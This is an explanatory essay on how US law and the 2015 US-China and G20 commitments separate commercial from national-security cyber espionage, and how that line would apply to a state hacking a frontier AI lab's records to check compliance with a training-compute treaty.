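# Commercial and national-security cyber espionage, and where spying on private AI labs falls

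## Spying on companies, private AI labs and treaty verification: the background

Commercial espionage is spying by a state to give companies or business sectors a competitive advantage. National-security espionage is spying by a state to learn about threats, capabilities or intentions, whoever owns the target. In 2015 the United States and China, and then the G20 group of large economies, declared that states should not hack to steal business secrets for the benefit of their companies. Their declarations did not cover spying for national security. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are hard to fit into this distinction because much of what they keep on their computers interests both rival firms and foreign governments.

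Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). One state suspects that a company in another state is exceeding this limit, and its intelligence service has a way to read the company's internal records. Reading them without permission to check compliance with the treaty would be a verification intrusion.

Anyone with the company's records could work out whether it broke the limit by multiplying four numbers. A model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the share of that peak the company achieves, times the running time. A company might run 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At 40% of peak, the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which breaks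 the limit, but at 25% it is about 8.6 × 10²⁵, which is within it. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips fairly well from photographs of the building, but the share of peak speed achieved is recorded in the company's logs.

Competitors would like to see those numbers too. The chip count shows how large a model the company can train next, the share of peak speed shows how good its engineers are at keeping thousands of chips busy at once, and the dates suggest when the next product will arrive. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines the problem more fully for an agreement between the United States and China that prohibits any training run above a threshold unless the parties declare and monitor it. Monitors who inspect chip inventories, network traffic and the training workload could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.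 Even regular aggregate reports may reveal the timing of a lab's experiments. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the proof of compliance from everything else, but concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Such systems would also apply only to monitoring that both sides agree to, and would not limit what an intruder could read in the folder.

### Two reasons for spying on a company

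A trade secret is business information that has value because its owner keeps it secret. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung, in The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1*, define commercial espionage as the theft of trade secrets, negotiating tactics and the like to benefit a commercial enterprise. They give a clear example from 2014, when US prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers on charges of stealing technical data and information about trade negotiations from American solar, steel and aluminium companies to help Chinese companies. China called the charges preposterous.

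Brown and Yung cite the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human-resources agency, as an example of national-security espionage. The theft angered Washington enough to threaten sanctions, but it was traditional spying, because a list of government employees helps a foreign intelligence service and wouldn't help a steelmaker increase its sales.

Stealing aircraft designs is harder to classify as either commercial or national-security espionage. If a state's hackers copy the plans of a military transport plane from the foreign firm that builds it, the state's air force learns the plane's range, payload and weak points. A domestic manufacturer also learns how to build a similar plane, which it sells to the air force at a profit, and it may reuse the wing design in an airliner. Brown and Yung note that stealing weapons technology in general can serve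 both military and commercial ends. They add that a state may steal medical or energy technology for commercial gain and also end up with better military medicine or less dependence on imported fuel.

The United States classifies such cases by the purpose of the spying and who benefits from it, not by its target. The 2015 understanding between the two presidents follows this competitive-advantage test. Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?* reproduces the text, which bans theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Intent is hard to observe from outside, but investigators can sometimes trace onward use, meaning what the collecting state does with the information and who receives it.

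Fidler (2013) instead defines the terms by target. In *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law*, "economic espionage" is any covert attempt by a state to acquire the trade secrets of foreign private enterprises, and "traditional espionage" is spying on governments. The intelligence service in the opening case therefore commits economic espionage when it copies the company's logs, whatever its reasons. Under the competitive-advantage test, it may well be doing national-security work, so people who agree on the facts can still classify the case differently. Fidler also observed that many countries, including China, saw no difference between economic and traditional espionage.

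### The law on peacetime espionage

No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime, as the Pentagon's general counsel said in a 2020 speech. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a paper from CCDCOE (a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn), quotes the speech and describes the prevailing opinion among lawyers that customary law doesn't ban economic cyber espionage either. Several authors also deny that general international law distinguishes economic from other cyber espionage. If they are right, the line drawn in 2015 is a political commitment with no counterpart in general international law.

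The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires each member to protect trade secrets within its own territory. According to Fidler, this obligation mostly does not cover a government that hacks a company's servers abroad, and WTO members had shown no interest in bringing a case over such hacking.

Lawyers disagree sharply over whether breaking into a foreign computer violates the other state's sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts think copying data does not, so long as it causes no harmful effects on the other state's territory. The African Union, speaking for 55 states, rejected this view in 2024 and said that ["any unauthorized access by a State"](#) to computer infrastructure on foreign soil violates sovereignty.

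EJIL: Talk!, an international-law blog, reprints the passage. France takes the same position in CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, and Iran's version refers to intrusions into "public or private" systems, which would include those of a private AI lab.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues for the stricter view by analogy. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if it damages nothing, and American officials said this about the Chinese surveillance balloon of early 2023. Police who investigate a crime on foreign soil without consent also violate sovereignty, however careful they are. Terry sees no reason why a remote search of a server should be different, and says that anyone who wants an exception for cyber espionage has to show that states have accepted one.

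The reply is that states have done so through their behaviour. Fidler thought that states had practised and tolerated spying for so long that appeals to sovereignty could no longer be taken seriously. The Pentagon's counsel drew a similar conclusion from many governments' silence about countless publicly known intrusions. But silence is poor evidence of what a government believes the law to be, and the African Union has now broken that silence. Terry's weakest step is to count China and Russia on the strict side because they objected to a clause on cross-border data access in a cybercrime treaty, even though both run very large spying operations. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), which also takes the strict side, admits that most scholars do not.

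In the opening case, secretly reading the logs without disrupting the training run would be lawful on the Tallinn majority's view and unlawful on the African Union's. An intrusion that crashed the run would probably be unlawful on both views, because most of the Tallinn experts think that calling an operation espionage does not excuse it if it is unlawful for another reason.

Domestic law is much stricter than international law, and the target state's criminal law will usually prohibit the intrusion. The United States, for example, has had an Economic Espionage Act since 1996. But these laws are hard to enforce, because extradition requests go to the government accused of the spying, and diplomats have immunity. An officer who works from their own country and never travels abroad runs little risk of arrest.

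### What a frontier lab holds

A lab's most compact asset is its model weights, the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A rival who copies them has the model without the cost of training, needs only enough chips to run it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Yet weights are rather poor evidence that a lab has breached a treaty limit on training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed in training, and the stolen file shows only the number of weights.

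Training code and methods may be worth more than weights in the long run, because a better training method improves every model a rival builds afterwards, whereas weights become outdated when the next model appears. Notes on failed experiments are also valuable, since each experiment used chips and time. If a treaty restricts training methods, they also become evidence of whether a party is complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) allows for agreements that limit training data or algorithms as well as the quantity of compute.

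Some of a lab's training data is text from the public web, which a rival can also gather. The rest includes examples the lab paid specialists to write and conversations with its customers, which are expensive or impossible to reproduce. A treaty inspector would mostly need to know how much data there was, while a rival would want the contents.

Chip and workload records are the best evidence for a compute limit, but they are probably the least valuable of a lab's secrets to a competing firm, which can't build a model from a utilisation log. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* goes further and argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry-level technical metrics, so publishing them would hardly alter the balance. That is plausible for general regularities, such as how capability grows with compute, but less so for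 one company's schedule or the faults in one cluster. A foreign government may value the logs more than a firm would, because they can show which facilities also do military or intelligence work.

Safety test results record what a model can do in dangerous fields and which ways around its safeguards the lab has yet to close. A competitor that stole them would learn the results without running the tests and perhaps find some embarrassing material, while an attacker would get a list of weaknesses to exploit. If a treaty limited dangerous abilities instead of compute, inspectors would ask for these files first.

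### Checking a treaty

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Some methods, such as inspections, need the other side's consent. Others are part of a state's national technical means, its own intelligence collection, traditionally by satellite. Wasil and colleagues list five national means for AI: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Their energy monitoring can include grid data that a state obtains by espionage, but the list does not include hacking into the lab. They class interviews, audits of training records and reviews of code as inspections, which require consent. A state that hacked a lab to verify compliance would be secretly collecting the kind of information that inspectors get with consent.

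Concerns about secrecy have obstructed treaty inspections before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but, as Daley recounts, they were also opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Disputes over commercial confidentiality also helped to end the talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, because fermenters that could make a weapon are more often used to make beer or vaccines.

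Compute is the leading candidate for monitoring AI. The main reason, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that frontier models cannot do without it. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that might protect secrets by combining purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified facility that runs privacy-preserving computations on the results. None of this is ready to install. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. Until they work, a government that suspects a violation can rely on satellites, informants and hacking.

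As of early December 2026, there is also no treaty in force that caps the training of AI models and lets the parties check one another, so there is nothing yet to verify. The September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but no binding agreement. The treaty that 29 countries signed in July sets up an intergovernmental organisation (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel and a forum for discussion (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In November, countries in separate talks on autonomous weapons agreed to keep talking for two more years (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*,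 2026). In early December, Mills wrote in *Global AI Rules Urged to Prevent Extinction Risk* (2026) that no independent body exists to verify AI systems.

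## How the United States came to separate two kinds of spying, to 2014

When the Cold War ended, American officials argued over whether their intelligence agencies should start spying for American companies. Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, proposed in 1991 that they should. The United States already stole secrets to stay ahead militarily, and he saw no reason to treat economic strength differently. Robert Gates, who became director later that year, opposed this and liked to quote an officer who said he was prepared to die for his country but not for a company. Choosing which companies to help would also have been difficult. If the CIA stole the design of a German engine, it would have to decide whether to give it to Ford or General Motors, and whether a Japanese-owned factory in Ohio counted as American. Gates won the argument, and later administrations kept to his position, at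 least officially.

### The Economic Espionage Act

In October 1996 Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act to punish people who stole from American companies. The act created two federal crimes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) distinguishes by what the thief intends and who benefits.

Section 1831 of the U.S. Code, under *Economic espionage*, applies to anyone who knowingly steals, copies or receives a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities or agents. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Section 1832 covers commercial theft and carries a maximum of 10 years in prison. To convict under Section 1832, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and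 intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

An organisation that commits economic espionage can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided. If a company helped a foreign government steal a training method that would have cost the company $500 million to develop, the fine could in principle reach $1.5 billion.

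The name "economic espionage" is misleading, because section 1831 doesn't require an economic motive or benefit. Section 1832 does require an economic benefit, but the House committee that reported the bill wrote that a strategic or tactical benefit would be enough under section 1831. If a California lab's chip logs were trade secrets, a Chinese officer who copied them only to check the lab's compliance with a treaty would therefore probably commit economic espionage under American law. If an American officer did the same to a lab in Beijing, Washington would call it national-security espionage. The Act wouldn't apply to that officer, because section 1833 exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies.

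### The quarrel with Europe

Many Europeans suspected that the United States was already doing what Turner had proposed. They focused on Echelon, a system that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used to intercept satellite communications. Reports to the European Parliament in the late 1990s collected examples, including a $6 billion sale of airliners to Saudi Arabia in 1994. According to the Baltimore Sun, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects America's signals intelligence, had intercepted Airbus's faxes and phone calls and found its agents offering bribes to a Saudi official. The NSA passed this information to American officials who were promoting a rival bid by Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, and the American companies won.

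James Woolsey, who had run the CIA from 1993 to 1995, answered the Europeans in the Wall Street Journal in March 2000. He admitted that the United States had spied on European companies, but wrote that most European technology wasn't worth stealing. He gave the companies' bribery as a reason for the spying. American law had forbidden companies to bribe foreign officials since 1977, while some European countries had let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes. Woolsey wrote that when American agencies caught a European company paying bribes, they complained to the government it was bribing and told the American competitors nothing.

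Woolsey distinguished the purpose of the spying from its effects. An American company may win a contract because its government exposed a bribe, and it certainly benefits commercially, but it receives no secrets and still has to make the better offer. The Airbus case fits this defence rather badly, since the information reached officials who were campaigning for a particular bid. Outsiders also had no way to check what the spying was for. In 2001 the European Parliament noted the American justification but warned that detailed interception of companies' communications could also serve competitive purposes.

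### The Chinese army unit

By 2013 the United States was the country complaining about spying. That February, Mandiant, an American security company, published a report that traced a hacking group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, in Shanghai. The group had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. It stayed in a victim's network for nearly a year on average, and took 6.5 terabytes of data from one organisation in ten months.

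China's defence ministry replied that internet addresses prove little, since hackers can use other people's. A more serious gap was that Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the files it saw leaving the victims' networks. It inferred a commercial purpose partly because many victims were in industries that China's five-year plan had marked for growth.

The Justice Department tried to fill this gap in May 2014 by charging five of the unit's officers, the first time it had brought such hacking charges against officers of a foreign state. For each theft, the indictment identified what a Chinese company or industry stood to gain.

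| Victim | What prosecutors said the hackers took | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear plants) | Designs for pipes and their supports; senior managers' emails | It was building reactors in China with a state-owned company and discussing further business |
| SolarWorld (solar panels) | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production; its lawyers' advice | It was fighting a trade case against Chinese manufacturers |
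| US Steel | Names and descriptions of its computers | It was involved in trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | Network credentials for almost every employee | It had both a joint venture and a trade dispute with a state-owned company |
| United Steelworkers (a trade union) | Senior staff's emails about strategy | It was campaigning against Chinese trade practices |
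| Alcoa (aluminium) | Thousands of emails and attachments | It had announced a partnership with a state-owned company |

Few of these items are trade secrets in the ordinary sense of a design or a recipe. Of the 31 counts, one was for economic espionage, one was for theft of trade secrets, and the rest were for computer hacking and identity theft. The best evidence of who benefited concerned an officer whose unit had assigned him to do programming for a state-owned company. According to the indictment, his work included a "secret" database of corporate intelligence on the iron and steel industries. None of the five has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

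### Huawei and Petrobras

Between the Mandiant report and the indictment, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents, which showed that the United States also broke into companies.

In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo reported that NSA training slides listed the private network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, as a target. Brazil was about to auction the rights to a huge offshore oilfield. President Dilma Rousseff said that Petrobras threatened no country's security and that, if the report was true, the motive must be economic. The slides did not show what the NSA had taken, or that any American oil company had received it.

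The documents on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, were more detailed. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and read executives' emails. Der Spiegel added that the agency had copied the source code of some products. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army, and to understand its equipment well enough to spy on the foreign customers who bought it. The source code would have been just as useful to an American competitor such as Cisco.

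James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, responded to the Petrobras report by saying that American agencies did collect economic and financial information, for example to get warning of financial crises and to understand other governments' policies. But he said they did not steal trade secrets for American companies or give companies intelligence to make them more competitive. The White House gave much the same answer about Huawei.

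This answer can excuse the Huawei operation while condemning the theft from Westinghouse only if the distinction depends on why the state took the information and who got it, which are the two criteria in the competitive-advantage test. The owner of the computers doesn't distinguish the cases, because both companies were commercial enterprises. The kind of file doesn't either, since source code is at least as much a trade secret as a pipe layout. A rule that protected private companies but not state-owned ones would not help, because Washington defended the Petrobras and Huawei operations on the same grounds.

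But Clapper was asking other countries to trust his statement that the NSA kept its secrets from American companies, and neither the slides nor the source code proves it.

### The rule in writing

The Obama administration's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), issued that January and usually called PPD-28, lets agencies collect trade secrets and other private business information from foreign companies only to protect the national security of the United States, an ally or a partner. Agencies may not collect it to give American companies and business sectors a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, some economic purposes do not count as competitive advantage, such as "identifying trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction".

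The footnote allows much of the spying Woolsey had defended, including monitoring companies that evade sanctions. It is also the closest the directive comes to covering treaty verification. An AI company that exceeds a limit on training compute does not commit a trade or sanctions violation, but the footnote introduces its list with "such as", so other kinds of violation could qualify. An agency that broke into a lab to check for excess training compute could argue that this was similar to looking for sanctions violations.

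PPD-28 was narrower than the speeches about it suggested. It governed signals intelligence, so it did not restrict officers from recruiting an AI lab's employees. Unless a provision said otherwise, it applied only to the collection of communications or information about communications. An engineer's email about a training run clearly qualifies, but a utilisation log stored on a server may not. In a status report on the directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies not to read this limit too narrowly when deciding which information to protect. The office also required every agency that collects signals intelligence to include the rule on trade secrets in its own procedures.

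### Executive Order 14086

In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of PPD-28. The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) kept only two sections and a classified annex, and neither section contained the rule on trade secrets. Executive Order 14086, published in the Federal Register as *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), restates that rule in section 2(b) in almost the same words but omits the footnote on trade and sanctions violations. That footnote was the only passage that clearly placed the search for violations outside "competitive advantage". Omitting it did not forbid such searches, but a lawyer defending a verification intrusion would now have to argue the point from the general rule.

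The general rule is quite permissive, though. The order takes its definition of "national security" from the American rules on classified information, where the term means the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. Foreign relations plainly include whether another country is keeping a treaty.

An agency must also show that its collection serves at least one of twelve listed objectives. Several could cover a foreign AI lab, although treaty verification is not on the list. One is to understand the capabilities, intentions or activities of a foreign government or of an entity acting for it or under its control. This would fit a lab that takes orders from the state. For an independent company, the agency could use the objective on foreign organisations that pose a current or potential threat to national security. Because the threat need only be potential, an agency can easily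 meet this objective if it believes that the lab's next model will be dangerous.

Other objectives depend on what the lab's models can do or who uses them. The objective of protecting against foreign military capabilities would cover a lab that works for an army. The one on weapons of mass destruction extends to "related technologies", which might include a model that helps people design pathogens. The one on cybersecurity threats would apply to a model that finds and exploits software flaws. A lab that obtained banned chips through front companies could fall under sanctions evasion, but only if the evasion was related to another objective. The objective on transnational threats to global security gives climate change and public health risks among its examples. The list doesn't mention AI, but it is open-ended. This objective is perhaps the most natural fit for a treaty meant to stop any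 country from losing control of an AI system.

An agency that wanted to verify a treaty could therefore easily find an objective that covered it. If none applied, the President could add one. The Director of National Intelligence must publish additions unless the President decides that doing so would endanger national security, so the public list may be incomplete.

The order's other conditions could be more of an obstacle. The collection must be necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, and the agency must consider less intrusive sources and prefer them where feasible and appropriate. If a treaty provided for inspections, the agency would have to explain why they were not enough. It might argue that it needed a second source to confirm what inspectors had reported, since the order allows signals intelligence to provide "alternative pathways for validation".

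A foreign lab that thought the United States had stolen its secrets for a competitor would have little recourse under the order. The order's complaints procedure is for individuals whose personal information came from an approved country or region, and they may not complain on behalf of an organisation. Its detailed rules on sharing and retention also concern personal information. The order has no separate rule on who may later receive trade secrets that an agency collected lawfully and in a targeted way. Officials inside the government, such as inspectors general, are responsible for enforcement.

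Executive Order 14086 still appears to be in force. In September 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* found that the intelligence agencies' procedures complied with it, though the review compared documents and did not investigate whether anyone had passed secrets to a company. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* reported on 19 November 2026 that American and European officials were defending their data-transfer agreement, which depends on a review court that the order created. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published in June by the privacy group noyb, also treated the order as current, but pointed out that President Trump could change it at any moment and was not bound by it.

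### Where other countries drew the line

Even the closest allies of the United States had not written the American rule into their laws. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 lets British foreign intelligence agencies act in the interests of the country's "economic well-being", which the act lists separately from national security. The phrase does not authorise theft on behalf of a particular company, and British governments have denied doing that. But the act has no equivalent of the American ban, and a government could easily argue that a large export contract contributes to economic well-being. Parliament later tightened the rules on interception warrants, so that economic well-being can justify a warrant only where it is also relevant to national security.

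Australia's foreign intelligence service is also allowed to work for the country's economic well-being. In 2004 Australia and Timor-Leste were negotiating over oil and gas beneath the Timor Sea. Timor-Leste later alleged that Australian officers, posing as aid workers, had placed listening devices in its government offices to learn its negotiating position. In 2013 it began an arbitration to have the resulting treaty declared invalid. That December Australian agents raided the Canberra office of a lawyer acting for Timor-Leste and took documents about the case.

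Timor-Leste then sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over the raid. In March 2014 the court ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the documents in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the court never ruled on the alleged bugging or on whether spying for economic gain is lawful.

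The alleged bugging reverses the problem posed by a private AI lab. Its target was a government, so Fidler's definition would make it traditional espionage, but the stakes were commercial. The Australian treasury and the energy companies with rights to the gas, including Australia's Woodside, all stood to gain revenue. Under the competitive-advantage test, the classification depends on whether Australia was spying to help those companies or to get a better deal for the state. A government can easily want both, and the American wording gives little guidance when one act serves both purposes.

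China didn't accept the distinction before 2015. Its officials said China opposed all hacking and was a major victim of it, and after the Snowden disclosures they accused the United States of a double standard. In April 2014 President Xi Jinping set out a concept of national security that included economic and technological security and called economic security its foundation. On that view, helping a state-owned steelmaker catch up with foreign rivals can be national-security work, so the American test no longer separates most commercial spying from national-security spying.

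### A rule for the country in front

Critics in China and elsewhere said the American rule suited the country whose companies already led, because that country had little to gain and much to lose from the theft of commercial technology, but still had good reason to spy on other countries' weapons and plans. The United States had been less strict when its industry was behind. In the 1790s, when Britain banned the export of textile machinery, Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, wanted to reward people who brought foreign manufacturing secrets to America.

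The exceptions are open to the same complaint, because a government that brings many trade cases benefits from a rule that lets it spy on trade violations. In February 2014 the New York Times reported that Australia's signals-intelligence agency had listened to Indonesian officials discussing trade disputes with the United States, including their talks with an American law firm, and had offered to share what it learned with the NSA. Three months later the United States charged Chinese officers with, among other things, reading SolarWorld's legal advice about a trade case. The cases differ in that Indonesia was a government defending its own policies and SolarWorld was a company, but American officials probably find that difference more convincing than Indonesian or Chinese officials do.

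The American answer was that the rule protected competition in general. When Attorney General Eric Holder announced the indictment, he said that companies should succeed by innovating and competing, not through a government's ability to steal business secrets. A company in any country has less reason to pay for research if a foreign state can give the results to its rivals. The United States may also lose something by this restraint, since American firms did not lead in every field and Huawei's source code was valuable.

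This is a reasonable defence of the ban on stealing for companies, and the rule isn't bad just because it serves the country proposing it. The critics have a stronger argument about who applies it. Each government decides for itself which of its economic interests count as security, and the United States had defined security broadly. China protested the indictment by suspending its cyber working group with the United States, but sixteen months later it accepted the American distinction in the 2015 understanding.

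## What the United States, China and the G20 agreed in 2015

In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials soon linked to China, had broken into the Office of Personnel Management. They took background-check files on about 21.5 million people, and the files included lists of relatives, debts and foreign contacts. Good Authority's *What you need to know about the cyberspying deal with China* (2015) reports that Washington withdrew staff from its Beijing embassy because it feared the files would expose CIA officers. But James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that one had to salute the Chinese for the breach and that American agencies would have done the same given the chance.

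Officials took a different view of theft from companies, and on 1 April 2015 President Obama signed Executive Order 13694, which created a new way to punish it. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) explains that the order let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone responsible for hacking that took significant amounts of trade secrets for commercial or competitive advantage. It also barred such people from entering the country. The Treasury could also sanction a company that knowingly used the stolen secrets. Large Chinese exporters with dollar accounts could not ignore this threat the way a firm that sold nothing abroad could.

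In late August American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies, perhaps before President Xi's state visit in September. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for talks with American security officials from 9 to 12 September. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets an act of aggression and warned of countermeasures. Rollins and colleagues mention press reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at American request before the visit. In Seattle on 22 September, Xi promised that the Chinese government would not engage in commercial theft in any form. Obama said the two sides finalised their agreement during meetings in Washington on 25 September, the day they announced it.

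### The operative sentence

Each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets with the aim of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The promise is very close to the ban Obama had imposed on American agencies in PPD-28 the year before, but it lacks that directive's footnote on trade and sanctions violations.

The promise applies to each "country's government", so it does not cover criminals or companies that hack on their own account. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. The wording doesn't settle whether the government has acted if a state-owned company, such as a steelmaker, hires hackers. Good Authority noted that the ownership of large Chinese companies is often opaque.

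Xi had flatly denied that the Chinese government stole commercial secrets, and Brookings raised the possibility that he may not have counted the army or the Ministry of State Security as part of the government. International lawyers would reject that distinction, because a state is responsible for what its army does. But the Chinese army formally belongs to the Communist Party, and Rollins and colleagues reported doubts about whether the agreement reflected the army's intentions.

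Brookings also wrote that the agreement does not cover companies in Europe, Asia, Africa and elsewhere. The wording is broader than that, since it doesn't specify whose property it protects. But China made the promise only to the United States, so if China stole designs from a Dutch maker of chip equipment, the company would depend on Washington to complain on its behalf.

A government breaks the promise if it steals the secrets itself or "knowingly" supports someone else who does. Paying a contractor to steal blueprints would break it. Tolerating local hackers probably would not, and neither would funding a research institute without knowing how it got its data. An accuser therefore has to show what the accused government's officials knew, which is usually harder than tracing the break-in.

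The promise covers only "cyber-enabled theft", so it doesn't apply to an employee who photographs documents or to a microphone in a hotel room. It also doesn't cover hacking that destroys a company's data without taking any, even if that helps a competitor. Brookings thought that China might switch from hacking to human agents, and that this would still help American companies because they can catch people more easily than hackers. China might also buy the technology it wanted. At the time, China's Tsinghua Unigroup was rumoured to be bidding $23 billion for the American chipmaker Micron.

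The deal covers only the theft of intellectual property, which it defines to include trade secrets and "other confidential business information". That includes most of what the Chinese officers indicted in 2014 had allegedly taken, although a trade union's campaign strategy may not qualify. Government personnel files are not business information, and neither, usually, are the emails of dissidents, journalists and human rights groups, which Brookings listed among the targets that the deal left out.

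In the hardest cases, whether spying breaks the agreement depends on its purpose. The economist Gary Hufbauer suggested that defence contractors would remain permitted targets while telecommunications companies might not. Good Authority replied that the agreement restricts the goals of spying, not its targets, so China could still hack an American telecommunications company to listen to its customers.

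Good Authority added that China could steal American companies' secrets freely as long as it didn't pass them to Chinese companies. The agreement's text is slightly different. It forbids a government to steal secrets in order to help companies, but does not separately forbid it to hand over secrets it stole for another reason. Suppose a Chinese agency copies a jet engine design for the air force, and two years later an official gives the design to a maker of airliner engines. The United States would say this shows that the agency had meant to help companies all along. China could answer that the agency took the design only for the air force, and the text does not clearly rule that answer out.

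The advantage must also go to "companies or commercial sectors". Because the text includes sectors, a government can't defend a theft by saying that it meant to help the whole solar industry rather than a particular firm. But the text doesn't cover theft that benefits only the state, for example by giving it a better missile or a stronger position in a trade negotiation.

### What each side published and what the presidents said

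Each government published its own list of results from the visit, and the two presidents did not sign a joint text. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) contains the operative sentence under cybersecurity, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) repeats it word for word in item 48.

The Chinese list contains a second pledge, among its items on trade and technology, in which the two countries affirm that states should not conduct or knowingly support the "misappropriation" of intellectual property to give "their companies or commercial sectors" a competitive advantage. This pledge isn't limited to hacking, so it would cover bribing an engineer to copy files. But "affirm that states should not" is weaker than "agree that neither country's government will". The White House fact sheet, which has no section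 on trade, doesn't include this pledge.

The presidents differed more when they spoke, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama shortened the last part of the sentence to "for commercial advantage", which still made purpose part of the commitment. Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", but he did not specify a purpose.

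Taken literally, Xi's version bans much more than the written text. It would ban the NSA's copying of Huawei's source code, which the written text allows unless the NSA meant to help a company. Xi may have been summarising, but he used similar wording elsewhere that month. In Seattle he renounced "commercial theft", and in written answers to the Wall Street Journal he denied that China engaged in the theft of commercial secrets. At the press conference he added that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets "and other kinds of hacking attacks". All of these statements can describe a rule based on the kind of information a government steals, whereas the American rule is based on the purpose of the theft. Xi's phrases fit China's older position, that it opposed all hacking, at least as well as they fit the new agreement.

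### A dialogue, a hotline and no inspectors

The two governments also agreed to hold a high-level dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, starting before the end of 2015. The American homeland security secretary and attorney general would chair it with a Chinese official of ministerial rank. If one side thought the other was mishandling a request for help, it could raise the matter through a new hotline.

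*Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson* presented the dialogue as a way of ensuring that both sides kept their commitments. The fact sheet gave it the narrower formal task of reviewing how quickly and how well each side answered requests for information about malicious cyber activity. If an American company reported a break-in from a server in Shanghai, the FBI could ask the Chinese police for the server's records and complain at the next meeting if none arrived. It couldn't demand to know which agency was behind the break-in or which Chinese company now had the files.

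The choice of Chinese participants limited the dialogue further. The fact sheet lists the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the internet regulator, but not the army, even though the hackers charged in the 2014 indictment were army officers.

The officials met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreeing on guidelines for requesting help and rehearsing their response to imaginary incidents, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. In August 2016 the Chinese police ministry reported that the hotline was working. At a third round of talks in December 2016, both sides repeated the promise on theft, according to China Daily (2016).

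The U.S.-China agreement contains no inspections, standard of proof or penalty. Good Authority compared it with nuclear agreements, which rely on inspectors, and with Cold War limits on conventional forces, which satellites could check. Neither method works for hacking. Investigators can study the traces of an intrusion and watch whether a Chinese firm suddenly brings out a similar product, but the firm may have developed it independently. If American intelligence did find proof inside the firm, publishing it could reveal how the spies got in. The United States might know that China had cheated and still be unable to convince anyone else. Brookings expected the administration to keep quiet and private security companies to do most of the public checking.

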